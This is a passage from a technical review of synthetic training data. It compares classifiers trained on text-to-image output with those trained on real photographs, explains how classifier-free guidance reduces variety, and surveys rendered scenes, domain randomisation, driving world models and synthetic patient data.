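Räisä and colleagues argue that failures on toy distributions matter for photographs because a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where several of the same problems probably occur together. They accept that a metric can be useful without being perfect. Their argument is persuasive as a warning, but an engineer can't tell from a failed test how large the error will be on a particular set of images.

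## Image classifiers trained on pictures from text-to-image models

A text-to-image model can turn a list of categories into a labelled training set. For example, an engineer can prompt it with "golden retriever" 500 times and use the prompt as the label for every picture. These pictures have become far more realistic since 2022, but those from openly available models seem to have become worse as training data.

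### Thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025

The main evidence comes from *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, in which Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues compared thirteen text-to-image models that anyone can download. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and took 500 real photographs of each. With each model, they generated a synthetic set of the same size, 100,000 pictures, from prompts that contained only the category's name. To preserve variety, they set the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, to a low value of 2.0. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each set and tested it on 10,000 real photographs.

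The table leaves out three "distilled" generators, which are faster versions of other models. Its last column gives the classifier's accuracy on new pictures from the generator that made its training pictures.

| Source of training pictures | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the same generator's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
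| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures labeled new Qwen-Image pictures almost perfectly but mislabeled about nine in ten real photographs. Its accuracy on the new synthetic pictures shows that failed training did not cause these errors.

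Average accuracy in the table fell from 45.5% for 2022 (a single model) to 30.5% for 2023, barely changed for 2024 at 29.6%, then fell to 17.3% for 2025. The three distilled models, which finish a picture in four denoising steps instead of 50, all did worse than their slower counterparts, so age is not the only factor. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, from 2023, scored 10.3%, about as low as Qwen-Image from 2025.

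Generators that followed prompts more closely tended to produce worse training data. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was inversely related to two standard measures of prompt-following, one of which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. This makes some sense when the prompt is only a category name, because the newer models often put the object in the centre of the frame, clearly visible, against a blurred or plain background. Such a picture matches the prompt "golden retriever", but real photographs also contain sofas, children and other dogs that are only partly visible.

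The same synthetic images were also poor training data for locating objects. The team used SAM3 to label the objects in both the real and the synthetic images, then trained a detector on each set. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false alarms. Training on real ImageNet images gave 20.2 AP, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 11.9, Flux-dev 6.5 and Qwen-Image 3.1. Networks trained to outline objects pixel by pixel showed a similar decline. Their average overlap with the reference outlines was 75.2% after training on real images, 49.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6% with Qwen-Image. The team reused the images from the main experiment, so these results extend the finding to other tasks but don't test it on new images.

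### What is wrong with the pictures

To find out what the synthetic images lacked, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from both real and synthetic images and trained new classifiers on what remained. If removing texture, for example, narrows the performance gap between classifiers trained on real images and those trained on synthetic ones, then texture was part of the problem.

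When the researchers converted every picture into a depth map, which records the distance to each point but no colour or texture, the gap narrowed. It was much wider for BagNet, a classifier that looks only at patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so can use texture but not the overall shape of an object. Shape was also imperfect, since the generators that gave the best results on ordinary pictures also gave better results on depth maps.

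The team then split the pictures by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry smooth changes in light and colour, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur. Classifiers given only low frequencies performed much as they did on whole pictures, but those given only high frequencies fell further behind their counterparts trained on real photographs.

Some of this fine detail disappears before the generator produces an image. Stable Diffusion and many of its successors remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a separate network called an autoencoder converts between the compressed version and pixels. The team compressed and reconstructed real photographs with three of these autoencoders, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs.

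| Autoencoder | Whole picture | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Flux | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Compression lowered the classifier's score by about 14 percentage points when the classifier could use only fine detail, but by no more than 3.3 points on whole pictures. Compression cannot explain why newer generators do worse. The autoencoders of Flux and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did almost the same damage, yet classifiers trained on pictures from Flux scored 19.3%, compared with 45.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

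The set of pictures also became narrower. The team measured density and coverage, which Naeem and colleagues proposed, and found that accuracy on real photographs was higher when coverage was high and density was low. Many of the worst generators had high density and low coverage, which means that their pictures were concentrated in a small part of the real distribution. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Sana scored low on both, which suggests that many of their pictures lay outside that distribution. Stable Diffusion XL, for instance, tends to produce pictures closer to artwork than to photographs when the prompt is vague.

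Coverage is an imperfect measure, but a different kind of test gave a consistent result. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the synthetic pictures well, and increasingly so with newer generators, while classifiers trained on synthetic pictures from newer generators did worse on real photographs. Wang and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a late GAN. Most of the synthetic pictures are recognisable examples of their category, but together they leave out too much of it.

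These tests identify several faults without showing how much each one contributes. The faults also overlap. For example, a generator that draws every dog with the same smooth coat has both a texture problem and a diversity problem.

### How guidance trades variety for typicality

Text-to-image systems give up some variety on purpose. Sampling directly from what a diffusion model has learned about a prompt tends to give incoherent pictures that don't match the prompt well. Nearly all of these systems therefore use a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the model sometimes sees a picture without its label, so it learns to remove noise both with and without a prompt. When it generates a picture, it makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

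guided prediction = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, ε is the model's estimate of the noise and s is the guidance scale. With s = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With s = 2, the result is twice as far from the prediction the model would make without a prompt.

The usual interpretation is that guidance samples from a "sharpened" distribution, which is proportional to

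p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(s − 1).

The first factor is how often picture x occurs among pictures that fit the prompt. The second is how confidently one could guess the prompt from the picture. Guidance raises this second factor to a power, so pictures whose prompt is hard to guess become rarer.

Suppose the prompt is "deer", and 80% of the deer pictures the model has learned are daytime shots and 20% are night shots. A daytime shot is identifiable as a deer with probability 0.9, a night shot with probability 0.3. At a guidance scale of s = 2, the weights are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so night shots fall from 20% of the output to 7.7%. They make up 2.7% at s = 3 and only 0.02% at s = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion. A training set of 500 deer pictures generated at that setting would have about a 90% chance of containing no night shots, even though the model can generate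 them.

The sharpened distribution only approximates what a guided sampler produces, as Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. A diffusion model works through a series of noise levels, and guidance sharpens the distribution at each one. Adding noise to a distribution and then sharpening it gives a different result from sharpening it first, so the steps don't lead to the distribution in the formula. They worked out a case in which each "picture" is a single number. The numbers have mean 0 with or without the prompt, but the prompt reduces their variance from 2 to 1. The table applies their formulas to two common samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which does not.

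| Guidance scale | Variance in the sharpened distribution | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

In this example, both samplers lose more variety than the sharpened distribution would suggest, and DDIM loses far more. In another example, with two separate clusters, guidance also moved the centre of the output, which sharpening alone would barely have moved. The percentages for the deer therefore show the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

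Ho and Salimans found that, on ImageNet, a little guidance improved the match between generated pictures and real photographs, but a lot made it much worse. The FID (lower is better) was 7.3 without guidance, 2.4 at a scale of 1.3 and 21.5 at a scale of 5. Over the same range, a score that rewards easily classified pictures rose from 82 to 421. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of diversity could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes that strong guidance also tends to oversaturate colours.

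Its effect on training data is large. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), Fan, Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet's 1,000 categories at each of several scales, and trained a classifier on each set. In the table, recognisability measures how reliably an existing classifier identified the pictures, and diversity measures how much the pictures within a category varied. Both are for pictures generated from prompts that contain only the category name.

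| Guidance scale | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on real photographs, category names | Accuracy on real photographs, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 48.1% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 47.8% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 41.6% | 51.1% |
| 7.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 31.2% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 26.1% | 33.6% |

As the guidance scale rose from 1.5 to 10, the pictures became easier to recognise, but the classifier trained on them lost almost half its accuracy. A high scale is therefore a bad setting for generating a training set, even though it works well for making a single picture.

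Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2.0 throughout, so the decline they found is not simply the result of higher guidance settings. However, the same scale may affect generators differently. The best scale in Fan's experiments was 2 for Stable Diffusion, 1.5 for Imagen and 0.3 for Muse, the last two both Google models. Raising Stable Diffusion's scale from 2 to 7.5 lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. If 2.0 was too strong for some of the newer models, that could explain a good part of their low scores. Tuning the scale for each generator would make the comparison fairer.

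### Longer prompts recover some of the variety

If a generator follows its prompt closely, one remedy is to write more detailed prompts. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, describe each of their real training photographs in two or three sentences that covered the foreground, the background and all visible objects. They put the category name in front of each description and used the result as a prompt. Coverage rose considerably, as did accuracy on real photographs, especially for the generators that had done worst with bare category names. Shape and low frequencies improved, while texture and fine detail hardly changed.

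The captions also need to differ from one another. When the team used only 100 captions per category and generated five pictures from each, the models that depended most on captions benefited less from additional pictures.

The captions used in this remedy describe real photographs from the training set, so they contain real information about where dogs sit and what stands behind them. Anyone who has those photographs could usually train on them directly. The team therefore treats captioning as a best case that is impractical when no real pictures are available.

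Fan's results suggest that invented captions are a poor substitute for real ones. In their experiments at a scale of 2, captions of real photographs raised accuracy from 47.8% with bare category names to 55.0%. Sentences that the language model T5 wrote from the category name alone produced more diverse pictures than either of these prompts, but accuracy fell to 38.4%, probably because many of the pictures no longer showed the right thing clearly. Recognisability was 0.32, compared with 0.60 for bare names. Fixed templates such as "a photo of the large tench" did a little better than bare names, at just under 50%. T5 is an old model, and a current one would presumably write more sensible sentences, but it would still have to estimate how often each category appears in a given setting, such as golden retrievers on sofas, in real photographs.

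### Adding pictures from a fine-tuned generator

The strongest evidence in favour of synthetic pictures comes from Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*. They fine-tuned Imagen on ImageNet's photographs, so that it learned what each label means in that dataset, and set the guidance scale to help the classifier (1.25 worked best for the main model). A ResNet-50 trained only on the resulting pictures reached 69.2% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 73.1% when trained on real ones.

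Adding 1.2 million of these pictures to the 1.2 million real ones raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%. All 12 classifier set-ups tested improved, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. These gains are modest, but researchers had already spent years tuning their methods on the ImageNet benchmark.

Adding more synthetic pictures shrank the gain to 0.4 points at 3.6 million and eliminated it at 4.8 million. At 10.8 million, accuracy fell to 73.7%, well below the result for real photographs alone. At a very low resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, however, accuracy kept improving up to the largest set. Azizi and colleagues suggest that bias in the generator may be responsible for the decline. When synthetic pictures outnumber real ones nine to one, the classifier mostly learns how the generator depicts the world.

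This is consistent with the 2026 result because the two teams tested different things. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used generators as released and trained classifiers only on synthetic pictures. Azizi's team also found that Imagen produced very poor training data when they gave it short prompts without fine-tuning. Their success required all of ImageNet, and Imagen had already learned from a much larger collection of captioned images, so the extra accuracy may come from that collection. Fine-tuning is therefore a good option for someone with plenty of real pictures who wants slightly better results, but it helps little when real pictures are scarce.

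### More pictures, and tests outside ImageNet

One might hope to make up for poorer pictures by generating more of them. Fan and colleagues found that the classifier's loss L, a measure of its error, fell with the number of synthetic pictures D roughly as

L ∝ D^(−k),

for sets of between 125,000 and 4 million. A larger k means that extra pictures help more. Real photographs had a larger k than synthetic ones, even with the best prompts and guidance. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs similar to ImageNet's own, 64 million pictures from Stable Diffusion gave an accuracy of 55.0%. Half a million real photographs gave 55.7%.

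Their explanation differs from the one in the 2026 study. Across categories, diversity had almost no relation to k, while recognisability had a clear positive one. They concluded that the main obstacle was that the generators could not draw certain things at all. They add that diversity is hard to measure within a single category, so this comparison may understate its importance. Both explanations could be right for their time, because as generators improve, there are fewer categories they cannot draw, and the lack of diversity in their images becomes the larger problem.

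Classifiers trained on synthetic pictures did better when the test images looked less like ImageNet. The table compares classifiers trained on one million real photographs with classifiers trained on one million pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from 80 prompt templates.

| Test images | Trained on real photographs | Trained on synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (similar photographs) | 66.7% | 40.4% |
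| ImageNet-R (artwork and other renditions) | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 29.4% | 33.5% |

Adamkiewicz and colleagues took all their test images from ImageNet, so their results provide little evidence about cases like those in the last two rows. ImageNet's photographs are also a mismatched training set for recognising drawings, and a generator's tendency to produce artwork may help.

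Their restriction to open models also matters. Using captions as prompts, Fan and colleagues got 61.5% accuracy with Imagen, which was not publicly available, and 55.0% with Stable Diffusion. A result from one closed model of that period doesn't show that current commercial generators avoid the decline, but it is a reason not to assume that they share it.

Fan's team also trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images with captions instead of fixed category labels. They either replaced the original web images with synthetic ones generated from the same captions, or kept both and used one at random each time. The figures are average accuracies over 15 classification tasks.

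| Number of captions | Synthetic images | Real images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Adding a second image per caption helped a lot when there were few captions but made almost no difference with hundreds of millions. Part of the gain with few captions may come from having twice as many images.

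### Searching the generator's own training data

All of these comparisons leave out the option, often available, of taking real pictures from the generator's own training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, so someone who wants pictures of aircraft could look for them there. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that earlier studies had often compared synthetic pictures made for a particular task with real pictures collected for no particular task. An apparent advantage of synthetic data could then come from the choice of subject rather than from the generator.

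The researchers took a CLIP model already trained on LAION-2B and trained it further on one of two image sets. They generated one set with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts based on the category names. The other set contained real images from LAION-2B whose captions included a category name or that were similar to one according to CLIP. They filtered both sets in the same way. To evaluate each resulting model, they kept the network fixed and trained only a simple final layer on the benchmark's real examples.

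On a test of telling aircraft models apart, the classifier started at 64.9% accuracy. Training on 139,000 synthetic pictures raised this to 68.7%, while training on the same number of retrieved pictures raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 synthetic pictures to match 15,000 retrieved ones. When the classifier had to name aircraft without the extra layer, its accuracy was 39.5% after training on those 15,000 retrieved pictures and 28.9% after training on the 500,000 synthetic ones. Retrieved pictures matched or beat synthetic ones on all five benchmarks, and adding synthetic aircraft pictures to the full retrieved set made the results worse.

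Errors in the pictures may explain why. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew the wrong number of engines or wheels. Such pictures can teach a model what aircraft look like in general, but they mislead it about how to tell one type of aircraft from another.

The pictures also contained small blurs and other artefacts. Geng and colleagues separated the effect of these from that of wrong content by adding noise to retrieved photographs and having Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduced the artefacts but kept the scene. Even slight treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on the broader ImageNet categories fell little until the noise was fairly strong. Photographs treated with that much noise still showed the correct engines and were better training data than fully synthetic pictures, so both artefacts and wrong content did harm.

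Geng's team could test only early versions of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern text-to-image model had public training data at the time. The 2026 comparison covers newer generators and finds that the newer open models still do worse than real data on its test. But it compares them with ImageNet photographs, not with images from their own training sets, so it does not show how they would compare with retrieval.

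Retrieval is impossible when the original data are private, and it fails when the collection contains too few relevant images. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images and trained a classifier on its output. That classifier did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION.

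## Vision systems trained on rendered and simulated scenes

Unlike a text-to-image model, which learns what the world looks like from millions of pictures, a renderer can draw only what somebody has modelled, and only as often as somebody has specified. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from what its designers left out. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) divides the mismatch into an appearance gap, which covers how things look, including texture, light and sensor noise, and a content gap, which covers which objects and events occur, where, and how often. For example, Virtual KITTI is a set of rendered street scenes built to match KITTI, a collection of real photographs from Karlsruhe in Germany. Even perfect rendering would not make those scenes a good match for Tokyo, which has heavier traffic and many more tall buildings.

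### Street scenes from a video game

In *Playing for Data* (2016), Richter, Vineet and colleagues labelled almost every pixel in 24,966 frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. They intercepted the game's instructions to the graphics hardware, which let them recognise the same surface in different frames and label it once. Labelling took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per frame, compared with about an hour per photograph for CamVid, a standard set of real street scenes.

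They then trained a network to label the pixels of real CamVid photographs. The score for each category is the area that both the network and the true labels assign to it, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The table gives the average over 11 categories.

| Real training photographs | Game frames | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All 367 | None | 65.0% |
| None | All | 43.6% |
| A quarter | All | 63.9% |
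| A third | All | 65.2% |
| Half | All | 66.5% |
| All 367 | All | 68.9% |

The game frames outnumbered the real photographs by 68 to one but were a poor substitute for them. They were valuable as a supplement, since training on the game frames and a third of the photographs worked as well as training on all the photographs alone. In the mixed runs, half of each training batch was real, and the last stage of training used only real photographs.

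On KITTI, adding game frames to 100 real photographs raised the average from 59.0% to 61.6%. The entire gain came from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0% to 29.7%. The average over the other ten categories fell very slightly, and the score for cyclists dropped from 27.9% to 22.6%. The test set had only 46 photographs, so the scores for single categories are rough, but they show how the average can improve while the result for a vulnerable group gets worse.

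### Rendered faces that matched real photographs

Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Fake it till you make it*, rendered 100,000 faces and used them to train networks for two tasks on real photographs. One task was to find 68 facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes. The table compares training on real and rendered faces with the same procedure, and shows the results when the team left out parts of the method. Errors are percentages of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, and an error above 10% counts as a failure.

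| Training data | Error, common photographs | Error, challenging photographs | Failures in a third test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 3.37 | 5.77 | 1.17% |
| Rendered faces | 3.09 | 4.86 | 0.50% |
| Rendered, no hair or clothing | 3.36 | 5.37 | 2.17% |
| Rendered, no blur, noise, rotation or similar changes | 4.25 | 7.87 | 4.00% |
| Rendered, no label adaptation | 5.61 | 8.43 | 4.67% |

The other task was to label each pixel as skin, nose, hair and so on. Models trained on rendered faces scored slightly higher than those trained on real faces on one benchmark (92.0 against 91.6) and slightly lower on another (90.1 against 90.9).

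The last row of the table shows a mismatch in the labels rather than the images. A renderer marks the jawline where it lies in three dimensions, while human annotators follow the visible outline of the face. Wood and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to convert one convention into the other, using human labels from the real dataset but no real images. Without this step, training on rendered faces gave clearly worse results than training on real ones.

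The synthetic faces were also partly based on real ones. Scans of 511 people supplied the range of face shapes, and artists made 512 hairstyles and a wardrobe of clothes, glasses and masks. This approach probably works because a short list covers most of what varies in a photograph of a face, whereas a list of everything that can happen on a street would be much longer. Even for faces, the team could not simulate the wrinkles that appear with some expressions, or low necklines, because its model stopped at the neck.

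### Domain randomisation

Realism is expensive, and domain randomisation does without it. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network that finds an object on a table so that a robot can pick it up. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Put the object at a random position on a simulated table, with up to ten other objects around it.
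2. Cover the objects, table, floor and robot with random flat colours, gradients or checker patterns.
3. Choose the number and position of the lights at random, and move the camera slightly from its approximate real position.
4. Render the scene and record the object's true coordinates as the label.
5. Repeat this many thousands of times, train the network on the results, and use it on real pictures with no further training.

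*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal account of why this can work. Let x stand for the properties that matter, such as the object's position, and e for those that don't, such as its texture. The simulator draws the two independently and produces a picture o(x, e) with label y. Training minimises

L = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [loss(o(x, e), y)],

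which is the loss averaged over all the variations. If y does not depend on e, a network does best by making predictions that ignore e. A network that had learned to look for a red block on a brown table would fail on nearly every training picture, so training pushes it towards shape and position instead. A real wooden table is then "just another variation", as Tobin and colleagues put it, even though no training picture contained one.

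The variation has to be wide, because a network can memorise a small number of textures. Accuracy fell considerably with fewer than 1,000 textures. With the full method, the average error on real pictures was about 1.5 cm, and a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The error on simulated pictures was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomisation had reduced the gap between simulated and real pictures but not eliminated it.

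Randomisation also protects only against the variations that somebody included. When Tobin and colleagues left the surrounding objects out of the training scenes, the network's error on a lone object barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but its error with other objects on the real table rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Random textures had not prepared the network for clutter, which was part of the content gap. Developers also have to choose correctly which properties to randomise. Randomising the colours of traffic lights, for example, would train a self-driving car to ignore colour, which it needs to distinguish stop from go.

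### Domain adaptation and fine-tuning on real images

Domain adaptation uses real images, usually without labels, to reduce the difference between rendered and real data. In image translation, a network alters the rendered pictures until a discriminator, like the one in a GAN, can no longer distinguish them from real ones. Wood and colleagues warn that this can also change what a picture shows, so that its precise labels no longer match. Feature alignment leaves the pictures unchanged and alters the downstream model instead. A classifier learns to predict from the model's internal features whether a picture is real or rendered, while the model learns features that make this prediction difficult.

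In Beery and colleagues' work, the network clustered simulated deer separately from real ones, and they left open whether merging the clusters would help. *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with Synthetic Samples* (2021) tested this on the same camera-trap photographs. Reducing the difference between real and simulated deer made the classifier significantly more accurate on real deer than one of Beery's baselines, with no notable loss of accuracy on other species.

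Aligning the features of rendered and real scenes can backfire when the two sets differ in content. Suppose pedestrians appear in half the rendered scenes but only a tenth of the real ones. The overall feature distributions can match only if many rendered scenes with pedestrians get the same features as real scenes without them, which would make it harder for a driving system to detect pedestrians.

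Kar and colleagues tackled content directly. They started with hand-written rules that lay out a road and place cars, trees and houses at random. Their network, Meta-Sim, then adjusts the positions and angles of these objects, and the height of the camera, to reduce a distance between rendered pictures s and real pictures r:

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(r, r′) − 2 · mean k(s, r),

where k measures how similar two pictures are according to a feature extractor. The distance is close to zero when pictures are about as similar across the two sets as within them. Meta-Sim also trains a car detector on the rendered pictures and uses its score on 100 labelled real photographs as a second signal.

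The table shows average precision for car detectors on real KITTI photographs, at KITTI's three levels of difficulty.

| Training | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real photographs | 61.2 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Scenes from hand-written rules | 63.7 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| Scenes adjusted by Meta-Sim | 66.7 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| Hand-written rules, with image translation | 71.1 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Meta-Sim, with image translation | 77.5 | 75.1 | 68.2 |
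| Hand-written rules, then 100 real photographs | 71.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Meta-Sim, then 100 real photographs | 72.4 | 73.9 | 73.9 |

Translating the hand-written scenes helped more than adjusting their content, except on hard cases. After translation, Meta-Sim's adjustments still added 6.4 points on easy cases and 2.9 on hard ones, but nothing on moderate ones, so some of the content gap remained. Fine-tuning on 100 real photographs worked best on hard cases, by more than five points, and made the quality of the rendered scenes matter less. It is also simple, and anyone who has the labelled photographs that Meta-Sim needs could fine-tune on them too. Translation is more attractive when real images are plentiful but labels are scarce.

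Meta-Sim could move objects but not add or remove them, and its rules for building scenes did not include junctions or side streets. When a scene contained too many cars, it sometimes placed one inside another so that only one was visible. This made the images match the real ones better, but moving objects cannot supply one that the rules leave out.

### Driving simulators learned from video

Modelling streets by hand is slow, so developers now train generators, called world models, on video. These models produce video of a drive from inputs such as a road map, the positions of other vehicles, the car's own movements or a written prompt.

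In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced a world model for simulating driving, based on Google DeepMind's more general Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so Waymo's version can generate things its cars have never recorded, including a tornado, a lion and a lorry blocking the road. It produces lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic" and shows demonstrations, but its announcement includes no measurement of realism and no evidence of better driving in real rare events. Waymo also says that simulations converted from actual footage are the most realistic, which is a reason to be more cautious about scenes generated without it, such as the tornado. Waymo presents the model mainly as a way to prepare and test its driving system, while Bloomberg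 Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the simulated worlds as places to train the system.

There is better evidence that synthetic data helps in bad weather. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project at the chip company NVIDIA, used the road layouts of real clips to generate new versions in rain, fog, snow or darkness. A vision-language model screened the videos and rejected 3%. The team trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with or without an equal number of synthetic ones, and tested it on real clips. Adding the synthetic clips raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false lanes, from 0.458 to 0.506 in rain and from 0.524 to 0.572 in fog. Altering the pixels of real clips to imitate bad weather gave smaller gains, to 0.483 in rain and 0.551 in fog. With 20,000 real clips, synthetic data improved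 the fog score by only 2.4%.

*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier successes came from extra training. Researchers typically trained a model on synthetic data and then on real data, and compared it with a model trained only on real data for half as long in total. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training on real data alone, the detector scored 38.4. Detectors trained with data from five earlier generators scored 35.4 to 38.1, although one of those generators covered only some vehicle types.

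Their own method inserts new 3D objects into real videos and uses a world model to redraw the scene with suitable shadows and reflections. They added 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones. The table shows average precision at the higher of two resolutions, and includes results for a version in which they pasted the objects in without redrawing the scene.

| Length of training | Real data only | Objects pasted in | Objects redrawn by the world model |
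|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

With standard training, crude pasting gave most of the benefit, much as it did for Beery's deer. With triple training, pasting gave no benefit, while the redrawn scenes still had a 1.4-point advantage. Zeng and colleagues conclude that new objects help and that copies of existing layouts do not. But these scores come from an ordinary benchmark, where common cases count most toward the score. Objects inserted on the car's left helped more than objects on its right, probably because most vehicles in the dataset are on the left.

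*M4World* (2026) tested a detector on a rare case, trucks hauling trees. When trained on 50,000 real clips, the detector found only 1.0% of the target objects. Adding 500 synthetic clips raised this to 69.7%, while its score on regular scenes went from 66.7% to 66.8%. The developers had first adapted their generator with a few clips of the rare case. Those clips contain real information about such trucks, and the comparison doesn't show how much the detector would have gained from training on them directly. The result also covers only one type of object, chosen because the detector was known to fail on it.

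Recorded video can test whether a model recognises a truck, but not very well whether it drives safely around one, because a car that brakes or swerves changes what happens next. *OpenLongTail* (2026) therefore compares real and synthetic training data by testing a driving model in another simulator, on events such as work zones and unusual vehicles. The test measures collisions, but only in simulated traffic. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, cautions that gains on synthetic events may not reduce risk on real roads, partly because a generator steered towards "danger" can produce physically implausible scenes. According to the survey, the field still has no standard tests for the coverage of rare events, their realism or their effect on safety.

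### What changes when a simulator makes rare events common

Let π be the real frequency of a rare event. The target distribution is then

p(x) = (1 − π) · p(x | ordinary) + π · p(x | rare).

If a simulator supplies all the rare examples, the downstream model trains on something like

p_train(x) = (1 − π′) · p(x | ordinary) + π′ · g(x | rare),

where π′ is a frequency that an engineer chose and g is the simulator's version of the event. Generating more scenes raises π′ but leaves g as it was. A hand-built simulator can render a million deer, but Beery's main one drew them all from 17 animated models. A learned simulator has more variety, limited by its training videos and its prompts. Ren's prompts changed the weather and the time of day but deliberately kept the layout, so they could produce a familiar junction in fog but no unfamiliar junction.

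The change from π to π′ matters even if g is perfect. Suppose loose animals appear in one real clip in 1,000 but one training clip in 10, and a blurry shape is 20 times as likely in a clip with an animal as in one without. On real roads, the odds that the shape is an animal are 20 × 1/999, a probability of about 2%. In the training data they are 20 × 1/9, or about 69%. A model that learned the training data perfectly would apply the 69% estimate on real roads and brake for many shadows.

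Small additions of synthetic data may do little harm of this kind. *M4World*'s 500 clips made up about 1% of the training set, and regular detection held steady. Larger additions have less predictable effects. When Ren and colleagues trained an object detector on equal numbers of real and synthetic clips based on Waymo's public dataset, one of its three scores rose from 0.468 to 0.478 in extreme weather but fell from 0.446 to 0.439 overall. The same mix improved overall detection on NVIDIA's own single-camera data, so altered frequencies may not be the only cause.

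An engineer may want π′ to be higher than the real frequency, because missing an animal is usually worse than braking for a shadow. Importance weights can correct the frequencies if someone knows the real ones, but they cannot add a kind of event that the simulator never produced.

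## Synthetic patient data and under-represented patients

Synthetic patients are much harder to build from first principles than synthetic road scenes. A developer can model a lorry blocking the road without having filmed one, but nobody can write down how heart failure looks on the X-ray of an 85-year-old Asian woman without looking at real cases. Generators of patient data therefore learn from patient records, often the same ones that have too few under-represented patients. If a hospital has few such women in its files, it isn't obvious where a generator would get the information to produce realistic X-rays of more of them.

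### Bootstrapped and external augmentation

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set the problem up as follows. A developer has a base dataset S_base and wants a model that works on a target distribution Q. A generator learns from an augmentation source S_aug, and the developer adds its output to the base data. Augmentation succeeds if

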